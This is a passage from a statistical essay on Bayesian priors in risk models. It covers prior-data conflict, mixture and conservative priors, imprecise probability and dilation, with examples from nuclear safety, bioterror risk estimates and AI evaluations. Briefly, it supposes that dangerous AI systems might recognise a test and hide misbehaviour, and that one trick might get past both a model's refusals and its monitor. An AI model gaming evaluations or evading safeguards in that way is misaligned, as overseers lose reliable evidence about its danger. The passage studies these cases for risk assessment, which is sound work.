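The formal definitions give even more varied answers. The lognormal prior is worth 60 years of data if we compare variances, 156 under Morita, Thall and Müller's definition, and about 825 under Neuenschwander and colleagues'. On a log scale, the prior carries as much information as 1/σ², or 0.6, observed events. At the mean rate, 0.6 events take 156 years. Averaging the time over the whole prior gives about 825 years because events take so long to accumulate at the lowest rates. Morita, Thall and Müller's definition also depends on the vague prior used in its first step, and gives 26 years if that prior is a gamma instead of a lognormal. Reporting how a particular record would change the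 estimate is clearer. For example, ten years without an event would lower it by 12% to 14%.

A prior worth 0.6 events is weak, and it dominates only because a year of observing the whole world provides so little information. The reviewers' range of 0.01% to 1% is the same as the Reactor Safety Study's range for small loss-of-coolant accidents. In the nuclear case, 2,102 reactor-years without an accident cut the mean almost eightfold, but that record came from many reactors running at the same time. Epidemics are counted for the world as a whole, so the same evidence would take 2,102 years to collect.

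An epidemic would be far more informative than a decade without one. If a lone attacker caused an epidemic within the next ten years, the mean under the lognormal prior would rise from 0.39% to about 1.3%.

### Which nodes direct counts can move

The same calculation shows which nodes analysts can update by counting events. The table uses the fitted gamma and beta priors.

| Node | Exposure with the same weight as the prior | Useful evidence |
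|---|---|---|
| Execution of malicious code (SaferAI) | 4 or 5 attempts | Staged attacks |
| Attempts per year by one ransomware group (SaferAI) | 5 days | Incident counts |
| Attempts worldwide to cause an epidemic (Righetti) | 9 years | Counts, if secret attempts come to light |
| Epidemics caused by lone attackers (Righetti) | 60 years | Almost only indirect evidence |

Direct counts can shift the model's estimates for frequent events and for steps that people can safely repeat in a test. Attempts are more frequent than epidemics, so counting them provides useful data sooner, just as near misses did for nuclear analysts. To update the epidemic rate itself, the analyst has to use indirect evidence about the quantities that determine it.

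That evidence helps most where the uncertainty is largest. For biology PhDs, who contribute most of the estimated risk, the share who would try accounts for about 60% of the variance on a log scale. The number able to make and use a virus accounts for 35%, and the chance that an attack causes an epidemic for 5%. These percentages assume that the three quantities are independent and roughly lognormal. Even knowing the chance of an epidemic exactly would hardly narrow the overall range.

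Police and intelligence records could help estimate how many people try. Righetti notes that there have been about eight public ricin incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 per year, but that some experts believe the true number of people intending such attacks is more than 30 times higher. If secret records showed a similar undercount for epidemic weapons, the estimate would rise far more than decades without incidents could lower it. Righetti's figure already makes some allowance for undocumented cases, so the correction should be smaller than the full undercount.

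Uplift trials could change the estimate at the laboratory node much faster than waiting for events. In one of Righetti's scenarios, AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus and also helps with planning attacks. The number of capable people rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly risk from 0.15% to 1.05%, with a range of 0.15% to 12.75%. Part of the increase in risk comes from the assumption that more people would try if success were more likely. The laboratory trial with 153 novices found no sign of such a large gain, but it tested different people, tasks and AI models from those in the scenario.

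Counting events would also become more informative at the higher level of risk. The matching gamma prior carries only as much weight as about six years of data, and the lognormal's mean would halve after about 13 years without an event. But AI systems would change greatly in that time, so data from the early years would be weak evidence about the risk in later ones.

### Testing whether the prior and the data conflict

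A prior can also dominate data that contradict it. *Weakly informative priors and prior-data conflict checking for likelihood-free inference* (2022) describes a prior-data conflict as a case in which the prior puts all its probability in the tails of the likelihood. To test for one, the analyst calculates the prior predictive distribution, which is the probability of each possible result averaged over the prior:

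P(x) = ∫ P(x | θ) × p(θ) dθ

The analyst then adds up the probabilities of all results at least as extreme as the observed one. A very small total means the data would be very surprising if the prior were right. Kasperek gives 5% as a common cutoff, but used 0.1% to exclude only the most unrealistic combinations of priors and data from a set of test cases.

In the handbook's loss-of-coolant case, the lognormal prior gave a 24.5% chance of no accidents in 2,102 reactor-years, so the data do not conflict with the prior, even though they lowered the estimate so much. That probability would have fallen to 5% only after about 11,000 accident-free reactor-years.

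Another version of the test, by Evans and Moshonov, adds up the probabilities of all results that are no more probable than the observed one. *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) uses this version. In the loss-of-coolant case, this test gives 100% because zero was the most probable count. It can't detect that a rate is too high as long as zero remains the most probable count, so a one-sided test is better for long records with no events.

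For Righetti's range, the one-sided test would not show a conflict until more than 5,000 years had passed without an epidemic. But the prior gives only a 3.5% chance of an epidemic within ten years, so a single epidemic in that time would count as a conflict at the 5% level. The analyst should then question the model as well as update it.

### How a conjugate prior hides a conflict

Suppose an expert believes that an attack step succeeds about 20% of the time, with a 90% range of 7.5% to 36%, which corresponds to a beta(4, 16) prior. A security team then stages 20 attacks, and 16 succeed. Under the prior, the chance of 16 or more successes was about 1 in 14,000, so the data conflict severely with the expert's estimate.

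The usual update gives beta(20, 20), with a mean of 50% and a 90% range of 37% to 63%. This range excludes both the expert's 20% and the observed 80%, yet it is slightly narrower than the expert's original range. The posterior would be the same if the expert had said 50%, with a beta(10, 10) prior, and ten of the 20 attacks had succeeded, so the posterior alone doesn't show that the expert's estimate conflicted with the test results. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) describes this insensitivity to conflict as a known problem with precise conjugate priors.

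A robust mixture prior avoids the problem by allowing that the expert may be badly wrong. For example, the analyst can give 80% of the weight to the expert's beta(4, 16) and 20% to a flat prior, beta(1, 1). After the test, the analyst updates both parts and reweights them by how well each predicted the result, as with a mixture of several experts' priors.

| Successes in 20 attacks | Mean with the expert's prior alone | Mean with the mixture | Remaining weight on the expert's part |
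|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 20% | 93% |
| 11 | 38% | 48% | 37% |
| 16 | 50% | 77% | under 1% |

When the test agrees with the expert, the mixture gives nearly the same estimate as the expert's prior alone. After 16 successes, the expert's prior has almost no effect on the mixture's estimate, and the 90% range is 61% to 90%. After 11 successes, the result is in between. Its posterior standard deviation is 12.5 percentage points instead of 7.6, which appropriately reflects the doubt about whether to believe the expert or the test.

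A single heavy-tailed prior has a similar effect. Suppose the prior is centered at 0 and the data at 6, each with a spread of 1. If the prior is normal, the posterior mean is 3, halfway between them, and the posterior is as narrow as if they had agreed. If the prior is a Student's t with three degrees of freedom, the posterior mean is about 5.3, much closer to the data.

### When software gives different answers

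A conflict between the prior and the data also magnifies small errors in a calculation. *Discrepancy in the Results Generated from Bayesian Update of Lognormal Distributions* (Lin and Johnson, 2016) compares how two probabilistic risk assessment programs update a lognormal prior. RISKMAN divides the prior into bins and updates each one, while CAFTA replaces it with a gamma or beta distribution that has the same mean and variance.

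In the test cases, the prior had a mean of 10,000 failures per billion hours and an error factor of 10. With two failures in a million hours, close to what the prior suggested, the binned and gamma methods differed by only 9%. With two failures in a billion hours, the binned method gave 35 failures per billion hours and the gamma method gave 2.2. Both were wrong, since integrating the lognormal accurately gives about 5.4. The binned method gave 35 for zero, one or two failures, presumably because its bins stopped there.

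Lin and Johnson recommend that programs warn users when the prior and the data barely overlap. Such warnings would catch the most extreme cases but not all large errors. In one of their real examples, a gas turbine had no failures in 493 hours, and the binned estimate was 4.7 times the gamma estimate. This record had a probability of about 32% under the lognormal prior, so a conflict test would not have raised a warning. The gap again came mainly from the gamma distribution's excess probability near zero. Analysts should therefore check for sensitivity to the prior's shape as well as for conflict.

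### Remedies and their drawbacks

O'Reilly's *Appendix B Generic Failure Data* repeats a warning from Ma and colleagues that users of the US industry priors should check them against a plant's data before updating. If the prior and the data conflict, either may be wrong. In the example above, the expert may have underestimated attackers, or the staged attacks may have been easier than real ones. The analyst should look for such explanations before changing the prior. In a model with many nodes, testing each prior separately makes it easier to find the source of the conflict.

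If the data are sound, the analyst can switch to a wider prior, but choosing one after seeing the data invites suspicion that the analyst picked it to get a certain result. As a safeguard, *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) describes preparing a series of increasingly weak priors in advance and moving along it only until one no longer conflicts with the data.

A wide prior can cause problems too. In the loss-of-coolant case, widening the prior lowered the updated estimate of risk. *Bayesian Hypothesis Assessment in Two-arm Trials Using Relative Belief Ratios* (2014) also warns that a wide prior can avoid conflict with the data and still bias the analysis. Suppose an uplift trial finds a doubling of success, with a standard error of 0.3 on the log scale, and an analyst compares "no effect" with "some effect". If the prior for the effect has a standard deviation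 of 0.5, the result favors an effect by 3.7 to 1. If the standard deviation is 10, the same result favors no effect by 2.3 to 1, because the wide prior spreads its probability over implausibly large effects that the trial didn't find.

Mixture priors require a choice of weights. If the flat part gets a weight of 1% instead of 20%, the estimate after 16 successes hardly changes, from 77% to 75%. But after 11 successes it falls from 48% to 39%, so the weight matters most when the conflict is moderate. A mixture's effective sample size is also hard to state, because it depends on the definition. For a mixture of two equal normal curves, Neuenschwander and colleagues get 12.5 observations by comparing variances and 13.7 by their own definition. Morita, Thall and Müller's definition gives zero, because this mixture has no curvature at its mean. For other mixtures, the same definition tends to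 give high values, according to *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019).

Analysts can report results under several priors instead of picking one. After 16 successes, the expert's prior gives 50%, the mixture 77% and the Jeffreys prior 79%. The disagreement matters only if a company would add different safeguards at 50% than at 79%. In that case, the reader can see that the decision depends on whether to trust the expert. But the analyst chooses which priors to include, and could leave out one that would change the decision.

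### Conservative Bayesian inference

Experts can seldom justify a full prior distribution, but they may be able to defend one or two statements about it. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only those statements. The analyst chooses whichever prior consistent with them gives the worst result after updating on the data. Researchers in software reliability developed the method for safety-critical systems, which often have long records without failures.

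Suppose an expert will say only that there is a 95% chance that the epidemic rate is at most 1.4% per year, the top of Righetti's range. The worst prior then puts 95% of its probability at exactly 1.4% and the other 5% at a single higher rate, λ*. After t years without an epidemic, the posterior mean M is

M = [0.95 × 0.014 × e^(−0.014t) + 0.05 × λ* × e^(−λ*t)] / [0.95 × e^(−0.014t) + 0.05 × e^(−λ*t)]

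This is highest when λ* = M + 1/t. A lower λ* would add less risk, and a higher one would make the incident-free record too improbable. After ten years, λ* is about 11.6% per year and M is 1.6%. The table also shows the result if the expert adds a second belief, a 50% chance that the rate is at most 0.15%.

| Prior | Mean after 10 quiet years | Mean after 60 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal fitted to Righetti's range | 0.34% | 0.25% |
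| Worst prior with two stated beliefs | 0.89% | 0.56% |
| Worst prior with one stated belief | 1.6% | 1.4% |

The method protects against hidden optimism in the shape of the prior, such as the gamma distribution's large probability near zero. The data still contribute something. Without any quiet years, the remaining 5% of the probability could be at any rate, so the worst-case mean would have no upper limit. But with one stated belief, the result can never fall below 1.4%, however long the record, and hardly anyone would believe that the rate is exactly 1.4%. Adding the second belief nearly halves the ten-year figure, so it is worth asking experts for any further statement they can defend.

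The result is a cautious bound, not a best estimate. Multiplying such bounds across a model would compound the excess from node to node, so analysts should apply the method once, to the total or to the node that matters most for the decision.

### When a dominant prior is legitimate

A prior may reasonably outweigh the data if its weight comes from relevant evidence. The US prior for diesel generators dominates the record of any one plant, but it is based on 61,363 demands on similar machines. An analyst who relies on a dominant prior should be able to name its sources, explain why they apply to the new case and show that its effective sample size is no larger than those sources justify. The prior should also pass a conflict test that it could realistically have failed.

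Righetti's model only partly meets this standard. Righetti rates the evidence as strong for the number of people with the relevant education and money, which comes largely from official statistics, and for the number of deaths, which is based on data from natural epidemics. The evidence is weak for laboratory success, the share of people who would try, and the chance that an attack causes an epidemic. The prior dominates for these nodes because there is little else to use. Decision-makers may still have to rely on it, but they should treat it as judgment and keep its wide range.

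## Using a set of priors instead of one

A risk modeler who reports results under several priors still has to choose which ones to include. Some statisticians make the set of priors part of the model. They use the set to represent weak knowledge, update each prior with Bayes' theorem, and report the lowest and highest answers. This approach is called imprecise probability. Conservative Bayesian inference also uses many priors but gives only the worst answer.

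The argument for using a set of priors is that a single number can suggest more knowledge than an expert has. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, illustrates this with urns of 100 marbles. One holds 50 black and 50 white marbles, and another holds black and white marbles in an unknown ratio. An expert with a single prior might say 50% for drawing a black marble from either urn, although only the first figure has evidence behind it. With a set, the answer for the second urn can be 0% to 100%, which shows the difference before anyone draws a marble. With a single prior, the difference appears after repeated draws, because a run of black marbles, each put back after the draw, would change the estimate for the second urn but not for the first.

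A set of priors can also preserve disagreement between experts. Suppose one expert gives each of two independent attack steps a one-third chance of success, and another gives each a two-thirds chance. The chance that both steps succeed is then 11% for the first expert and 44% for the second. Averaging these gives 28%, which is neither expert's view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a set of priors to a committee in which each prior is one member's opinion.

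### The imprecise beta model

The statistician Peter Walley proposed the best-known model of this kind, the imprecise Dirichlet model, in 1996. A Dirichlet distribution extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes. With only success and failure, Walley's set contains every beta prior that has the weight of s imaginary attempts. If t is the share of these attempts that succeeded, the prior is beta(st, s(1 − t)). After x successes in n real attempts, its mean is

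(x + st) / (n + s)

The analyst fixes s but lets t take any value between 0 and 1. The lowest estimate assumes that all the imaginary attempts failed, and the highest that they all succeeded:

x / (n + s) ≤ estimate ≤ (x + s) / (n + s)

Suppose a security team stages 50 attempts at an attack step and none succeeds.

| Prior or set of priors | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
| Jeffreys prior | 1.0% |
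| Flat prior | 1.9% |
| Walley's set with s = 1 | 0% to 2.0% |
| Walley's set with s = 2 | 0% to 3.8% |

The parameter s is the effective sample size of every prior in the set, and it determines how fast the range narrows. The range starts at 0% to 100%, and its width after n attempts is s/(n + s), so it takes s attempts to halve the initial width. A larger s gives a wider, more cautious range. According to *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009), the Jeffreys prior has an effective sample size of half the number of possible outcomes, and the flat prior has one equal to that number. For two outcomes, these sizes are 1 and 2, so the range for s = 2 always covers the estimates from both priors. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, describe s = 2 as the usual choice,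 though a disputed one.

The range is a set of estimates, not a credible interval for the true success rate. At the top of the range for s = 2, the posterior is close to beta(2, 50), which leaves a 5% chance that the true rate is above 9%. The lower limit stays at zero no matter how many attempts fail, because failures can't show that success is possible.

### Sets that are too wide to learn

If s could take any value, the range would never narrow from 0% to 100%, because a large enough s can outweigh any amount of data.

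Philosophers call this problem belief inertia. The earlier example of the execution node, whose true value was either 50% or 20%, shows how it arises. One success in five attempts multiplies the odds of the higher value by about 0.38. The table shows how this changes a single prior and two sets of priors, and what happens if the team keeps succeeding in one attempt out of five.

| Prior probability that the true value is 50% | After 1 success in 5 attempts | After 10 successes in 50 attempts |
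|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47% | 0.02% |
| Every value from 1% to 99% | 0.4% to 97% | almost 0% to 0.6% |
| Every value from 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |

The last set includes one prior that is certain of the higher value and one that is certain of the lower value, and no data can change either. Priors that are almost certain cover the range between them.

Walley accepted that evidence can't narrow a set representing complete ignorance, but pointed out that it can narrow sets close to that one, as the middle row shows. Vallinder thinks the problem is harder to avoid. If a set must include every prior that the evidence doesn't rule out, someone with little evidence has to start with a set so wide that inertia affects almost all of their beliefs. To avoid this, they must admit that their choice of set is largely subjective, which removes much of its advantage over a single prior. This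 objection is less serious for risk modelers, who already rely on experts' judgment, but they need the experts to be willing to defend the set's limits.

Walley's model avoids inertia by fixing s, but this works only if the observations are reliable. Suppose the software that scores the attempts sometimes records a success as a failure. Under a prior that makes it almost certain that every attempt succeeds, 50 recorded failures can then be explained as 50 scoring errors, and the upper limit returns to 100%. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) analyses such problems. If scoring errors are rare, restricting t to between 1% and 99% is enough for the data to narrow the range of estimates again. Priors for yearly rates also need a restriction. Troffaes and colleagues note that if a set of gamma priors puts no cap on the prior mean, the highest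 estimate is infinite whatever the data.

### When the data contradict the whole set

A set with a fixed prior strength has a different weakness. Suppose an expert puts an attack step's success rate between 15% and 25%, and every prior in the set has the weight of 20 attempts. After n more attempts, the width of the range is

20 × (0.25 − 0.15) / (n + 20)

The number of successes doesn't appear in this formula, so twenty staged attacks halve the width from ten percentage points to five whether their results agree with the expert's view or contradict it. A conjugate prior hides a conflict with the data in the same way.

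In 2009, Walter and Augustin proposed letting the priors in the set vary in strength as well as in mean. *Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems under Prior-Data Conflict* applies this fix to component lifetimes. The table shows it applied to the staged attacks.

| Weight of the priors | Before the test | After 4 successes in 20 | After 16 successes in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 attempts | 15% to 25% | 17.5% to 22.5% | 47.5% to 52.5% |
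| 1 to 20 attempts | 15% to 25% | 17.5% to 22.5% | 47.5% to 77% |

When the test agrees with the expert, the strongest priors set both limits of the updated range, and the weaker ones don't affect it. When the test disagrees, the range widens because the weak priors move almost all the way to the observed 80% while the strong ones move less. *Bayesian Nonparametric System Reliability using Sets of Priors* (2016) plots the strength of the updated priors against their means, which produces a spotlight shape when the test and the expert agree and a banana shape when they conflict.

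The wide range shows that the prior and the data conflict, without a separate check. But its width depends on the lowest prior strength that the analyst allows. With a minimum of five attempts instead of one, the upper limit would be only 69%. The range also doesn't show whether to believe the expert or the test, whereas a mixture prior shifts its weight toward the one that the data favor.

### Common-cause failures

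Engineers have used sets of priors for common-cause failures, in which a single cause disables several redundant components. These failures are a major reason why backup systems fail, but records of them are sparse. Troffaes and colleagues discuss a system with four redundant components and 36 recorded failure events. One component failed in 35 of the events, two failed in the other, and three or four never failed together. Before seeing the data, the analyst expected all four to fail in 0.5% of events.

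| Prior | Weight in events | Estimated share of events in which all four fail |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 4 | 2.5% |
| Jeffreys | 2 | 1.3% |
| Mean of 0.5%, constrained noninformative | 10 | 0.11% |
| Mean of 0.5%, with the usual s | 2 | 0.03% |
| Set with a mean of 0.5% | 1 to 10 | 0.01% to 0.11% |

The highest single estimate is almost 100 times the lowest. Troffaes and colleagues conclude that setting s = 2 makes the estimates change too fast when a count is zero, and they recommend a range of 1 to 10 for s. The upper end is the number of single failures in a row it would take to halve the highest estimate for multiple failures, and they consider 10 reasonable. The lower end is the number of multiple failures it would take to halve the lowest estimate for single failures, and they consider 1 reasonable.

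A value of 10 for s may still be too low for the rarest events. If all four components failed together in 0.5% of events, there would be an 83% chance of seeing no such failure among 36 events. The record is therefore weak evidence against 0.5%, yet even the set's upper limit falls to less than a quarter of that. The cause is a prior with most of its probability very close to zero, which also distorted the loss-of-coolant estimate. With s = 100, the estimate would be 0.37%. Experts might choose a higher s if the analyst first told them that a share of 0.5% would still give a 95% chance of no four-component failure in the first ten events.

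In a second example, with invented but realistic numbers, Troffaes and colleagues combine two sets of priors to estimate how often customers lose electricity. The customers are supplied by two identical power lines and lose power when both fail. One set covers each line's failure rate, which is 0.175 to 0.525 per year in national statistics, and the other covers the share of failures that are double, which is 10% to 20%. In 12 years, these two lines had eight single failures and three double ones, so 27% were double. Multiplying the two lowest estimates gives 0.19 power losses per year, and multiplying the two highest gives 0.24. An AI risk model could use the same method for safeguards that fail together, for example when one trick gets past both a model's refusals and the monitor that checks its output.

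### How evidence can widen a range

New evidence can widen a range whatever the evidence turns out to be. Seidenfeld and Wasserman, who published the first systematic study of this effect in 1993, called it dilation.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a second coin whose chance of heads, β, is somewhere between 10% and 90%. The tosses are independent. You don't see the results, but you learn whether the two coins match. The chance of a match is

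½ × β + ½ × (1 − β) = ½

whatever β is. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the fair coin landed heads is then

P(heads | match) = (½ × β) / ½ = β

P(heads | no match) = (½ × (1 − β)) / ½ = 1 − β

Before the announcement, every prior in the set gave exactly 50%. Afterward, the range is 10% to 90% whether or not the coins match.

Dilation requires a finding that raises the probability of the event under some priors in the set and lowers it under others. This condition is also sufficient if the starting estimate is a single number. Here, a match raises the probability of heads if β is above 50% and lowers it if β is below 50%. If β were known to lie between 60% and 90%, a match would raise the probability of heads to 60–90%, and a mismatch would lower it to 10–40%. Dilation cannot occur if the finding and the event are independent under every prior in the set.

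The same thing can happen with an AI evaluation whose link to real harm is unknown. Suppose an AI system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a test raises an alarm for 30% of safe systems. Dangerous systems might set off the alarm more often because they misbehave, or less often because they recognize the test and hide their misbehavior. The next table shows the updated chance that the system is dangerous.

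| Share of dangerous systems that set off the alarm | After an alarm | After no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 10% to 60% | 8% to 33% | 13% to 24% |
| Anywhere from 40% to 60% | 25% to 33% | 13% to 18% |
| A single prior with a mean of 35% | 23% | 19% |

In the first row, either result widens the estimate around the original 20%. With a single prior for the link, the opposing possibilities nearly cancel and the estimate hardly moves. The analyst doesn't learn much from either method, but the set makes it clearer that the analyst doesn't know which way the evidence points. The second row shows that it is enough to establish that dangerous systems set off the alarm more often than safe ones, without knowing the exact link.

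*Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (Obradović and Ziegler, 2026) examines a real case in medicine, where doctors know a test's error rates only roughly. A test's sensitivity is the share of sick people it detects, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. If the two add up to exactly 1, the test is uninformative. The paper shows that a test causes dilation if the plausible values include one pair that adds up to 1 and another that doesn't. This definition is broader than the one above because it includes tests that may be useless but can't point the wrong way.

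In an influential study, chest scans for COVID-19 picked up 96.5% of the patients who had tested positive on a laboratory test. But the laboratory test makes errors too, so the scans' true error rates could differ from the measured ones. Although the scans had exceeded a benchmark from US regulators' guidance for COVID-19 tests, the data didn't rule out dilation, in which learning a scan's result widens the range of probabilities whatever the result is. AI evaluators face a similar problem when they check an automated grader against human labels that contain mistakes.

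### Is dilation a defect?

The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that dilation is a reason to reject using sets of priors at all. In his version of the coin puzzle, you know nothing about the second coin, so learning that it matches the first seems to give you no information about the first. Yet your estimate for the first coin goes from exactly 50% to anything between 0% and 100%. White also cited the Reflection Principle, which requires today's estimate to equal the estimate you expect to hold later. If you know that your range will be 0% to 100% whether you learn that the coins match or that they differ, you should apparently adopt that range now.

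James Joyce, a defender of imprecise probability, replied that the announcement is highly relevant. For anyone who knew β, a match would be evidence about the fair coin unless β were exactly 50%. Treating the announcement as uninformative therefore assumes, without justification, that the second coin is fair. Defenders answer the Reflection Principle objection by pointing out that the interval leaves out part of the belief. A prior with β = 90% moves to 90% after a match and 10% after a mismatch, which average to its original 50%. Every prior in the set satisfies the principle, even though the set as a whole seems to violate it. Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, finds this defense inadequate. Topey argues that combining Joyce's view with the principle can lead to inconsistent beliefs, so the view's defenders must either give a compelling reason to reject the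 principle or accept a precise estimate in White's case.

In *Demystifying Dilation*, Pedersen and Wheeler think that White and Joyce are each half right. Joyce is right that the match and the fair coin are dependent, and White is right that you may leave your estimate at 50%. An analyst using a set of priors can judge a finding irrelevant to an estimate even though the two are correlated. They support this with a bet. After each match, you guess whether the coins are both heads or both tails, winning one euro if you are right and losing one if you are wrong. If you choose by flipping another fair coin, you break even on average whatever the value of β.

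The bet shows that acting on 50% is safe, but it doesn't show that the match is uninformative, since someone who knew that β was 90% could make money by always guessing heads. Keeping the estimate at 50% also requires a separate judgment that the match is irrelevant, because applying Bayes' theorem to each prior gives β. Pedersen and Wheeler regard dilation as reasonable when the connection itself is unknown, such as when the result of one toss may influence how someone makes the next. Dilation is then a warning of a possible interaction. An AI test that dangerous systems may or may not recognize is closer to this case than to White's puzzle.

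Others have changed the update rule. Obradović and Ziegler mention two alternatives that rule out dilation, and *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) explores rules that can narrow a set where Bayes' theorem would widen it. An analyst who adopts one of these rules no longer updates every prior by Bayes' theorem, and would have to explain why a narrower range is justified when the link is still unknown.

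### Deciding with an interval

A range of estimates settles a decision only if every estimate in it favors the same option. Suppose an attacker will make one attempt at the step that failed 50 times. A success would cost $1 million. A safeguard that would stop the attempt costs $20,000, so it is worth buying if the chance of success is above 2%. With s = 1, the upper limit is just below 2%, and the safeguard isn't worthwhile under any prior in the set. With s = 2, the range extends to 3.8%, so the safeguard is worthwhile under some priors but not others. The range can still be used to work out how much more testing could settle the question. In this case, another 49 failed attempts would bring the upper limit below 2%.

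If more testing is impossible, the analyst needs a decision rule. Under one rule, the analyst chooses the option with the best worst-case expected result, which here means buying the safeguard. A more permissive rule allows any option that is best under at least one prior, which here includes both options.

Adam Elga argued in 2010 that no rule for making decisions with a set of priors works for a series of decisions. In a version of Elga's example, someone offers you two bets in turn on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Taken separately, each has an expected value anywhere between −$10 and $15, so it seems acceptable to refuse both. But accepting both guarantees a profit of $5. Elga concluded that estimates should be precise. Others then pointed out such a rule that forbids refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged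 this in an erratum. The example still shows why a company should compare whole plans, such as combinations of safeguards, instead of judging each part by its own worst case.

Dilation can also lead a developer who follows the worst-case rule to refuse a free test. Suppose that releasing a safe AI system earns the developer $1 million and releasing a dangerous one costs $3.5 million. With a 20% chance of danger, release has an expected value of $100,000. If the developer first runs the test that catches 10% to 60% of dangerous systems, the highest estimate of danger rises to 33% after an alarm and 24% without one. Release then has a negative worst-case value whatever the result, so the developer will withhold the system. A developer who foresees this would rather not run the test. Obradović and Ziegler prove a similar result for doctors, who never gain from ordering a dilating test and lose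 if it has any cost.

Studying the link first is a better way to manage risk than refusing to test. One way to study it is to run the test on systems that researchers have deliberately made dangerous. If these trials show that the test catches at least 40% of dangerous systems, the developer can plan to release the system only if the test raises no alarm. This plan has an expected value of at least $140,000, so the test is worth running if it costs less than $40,000.
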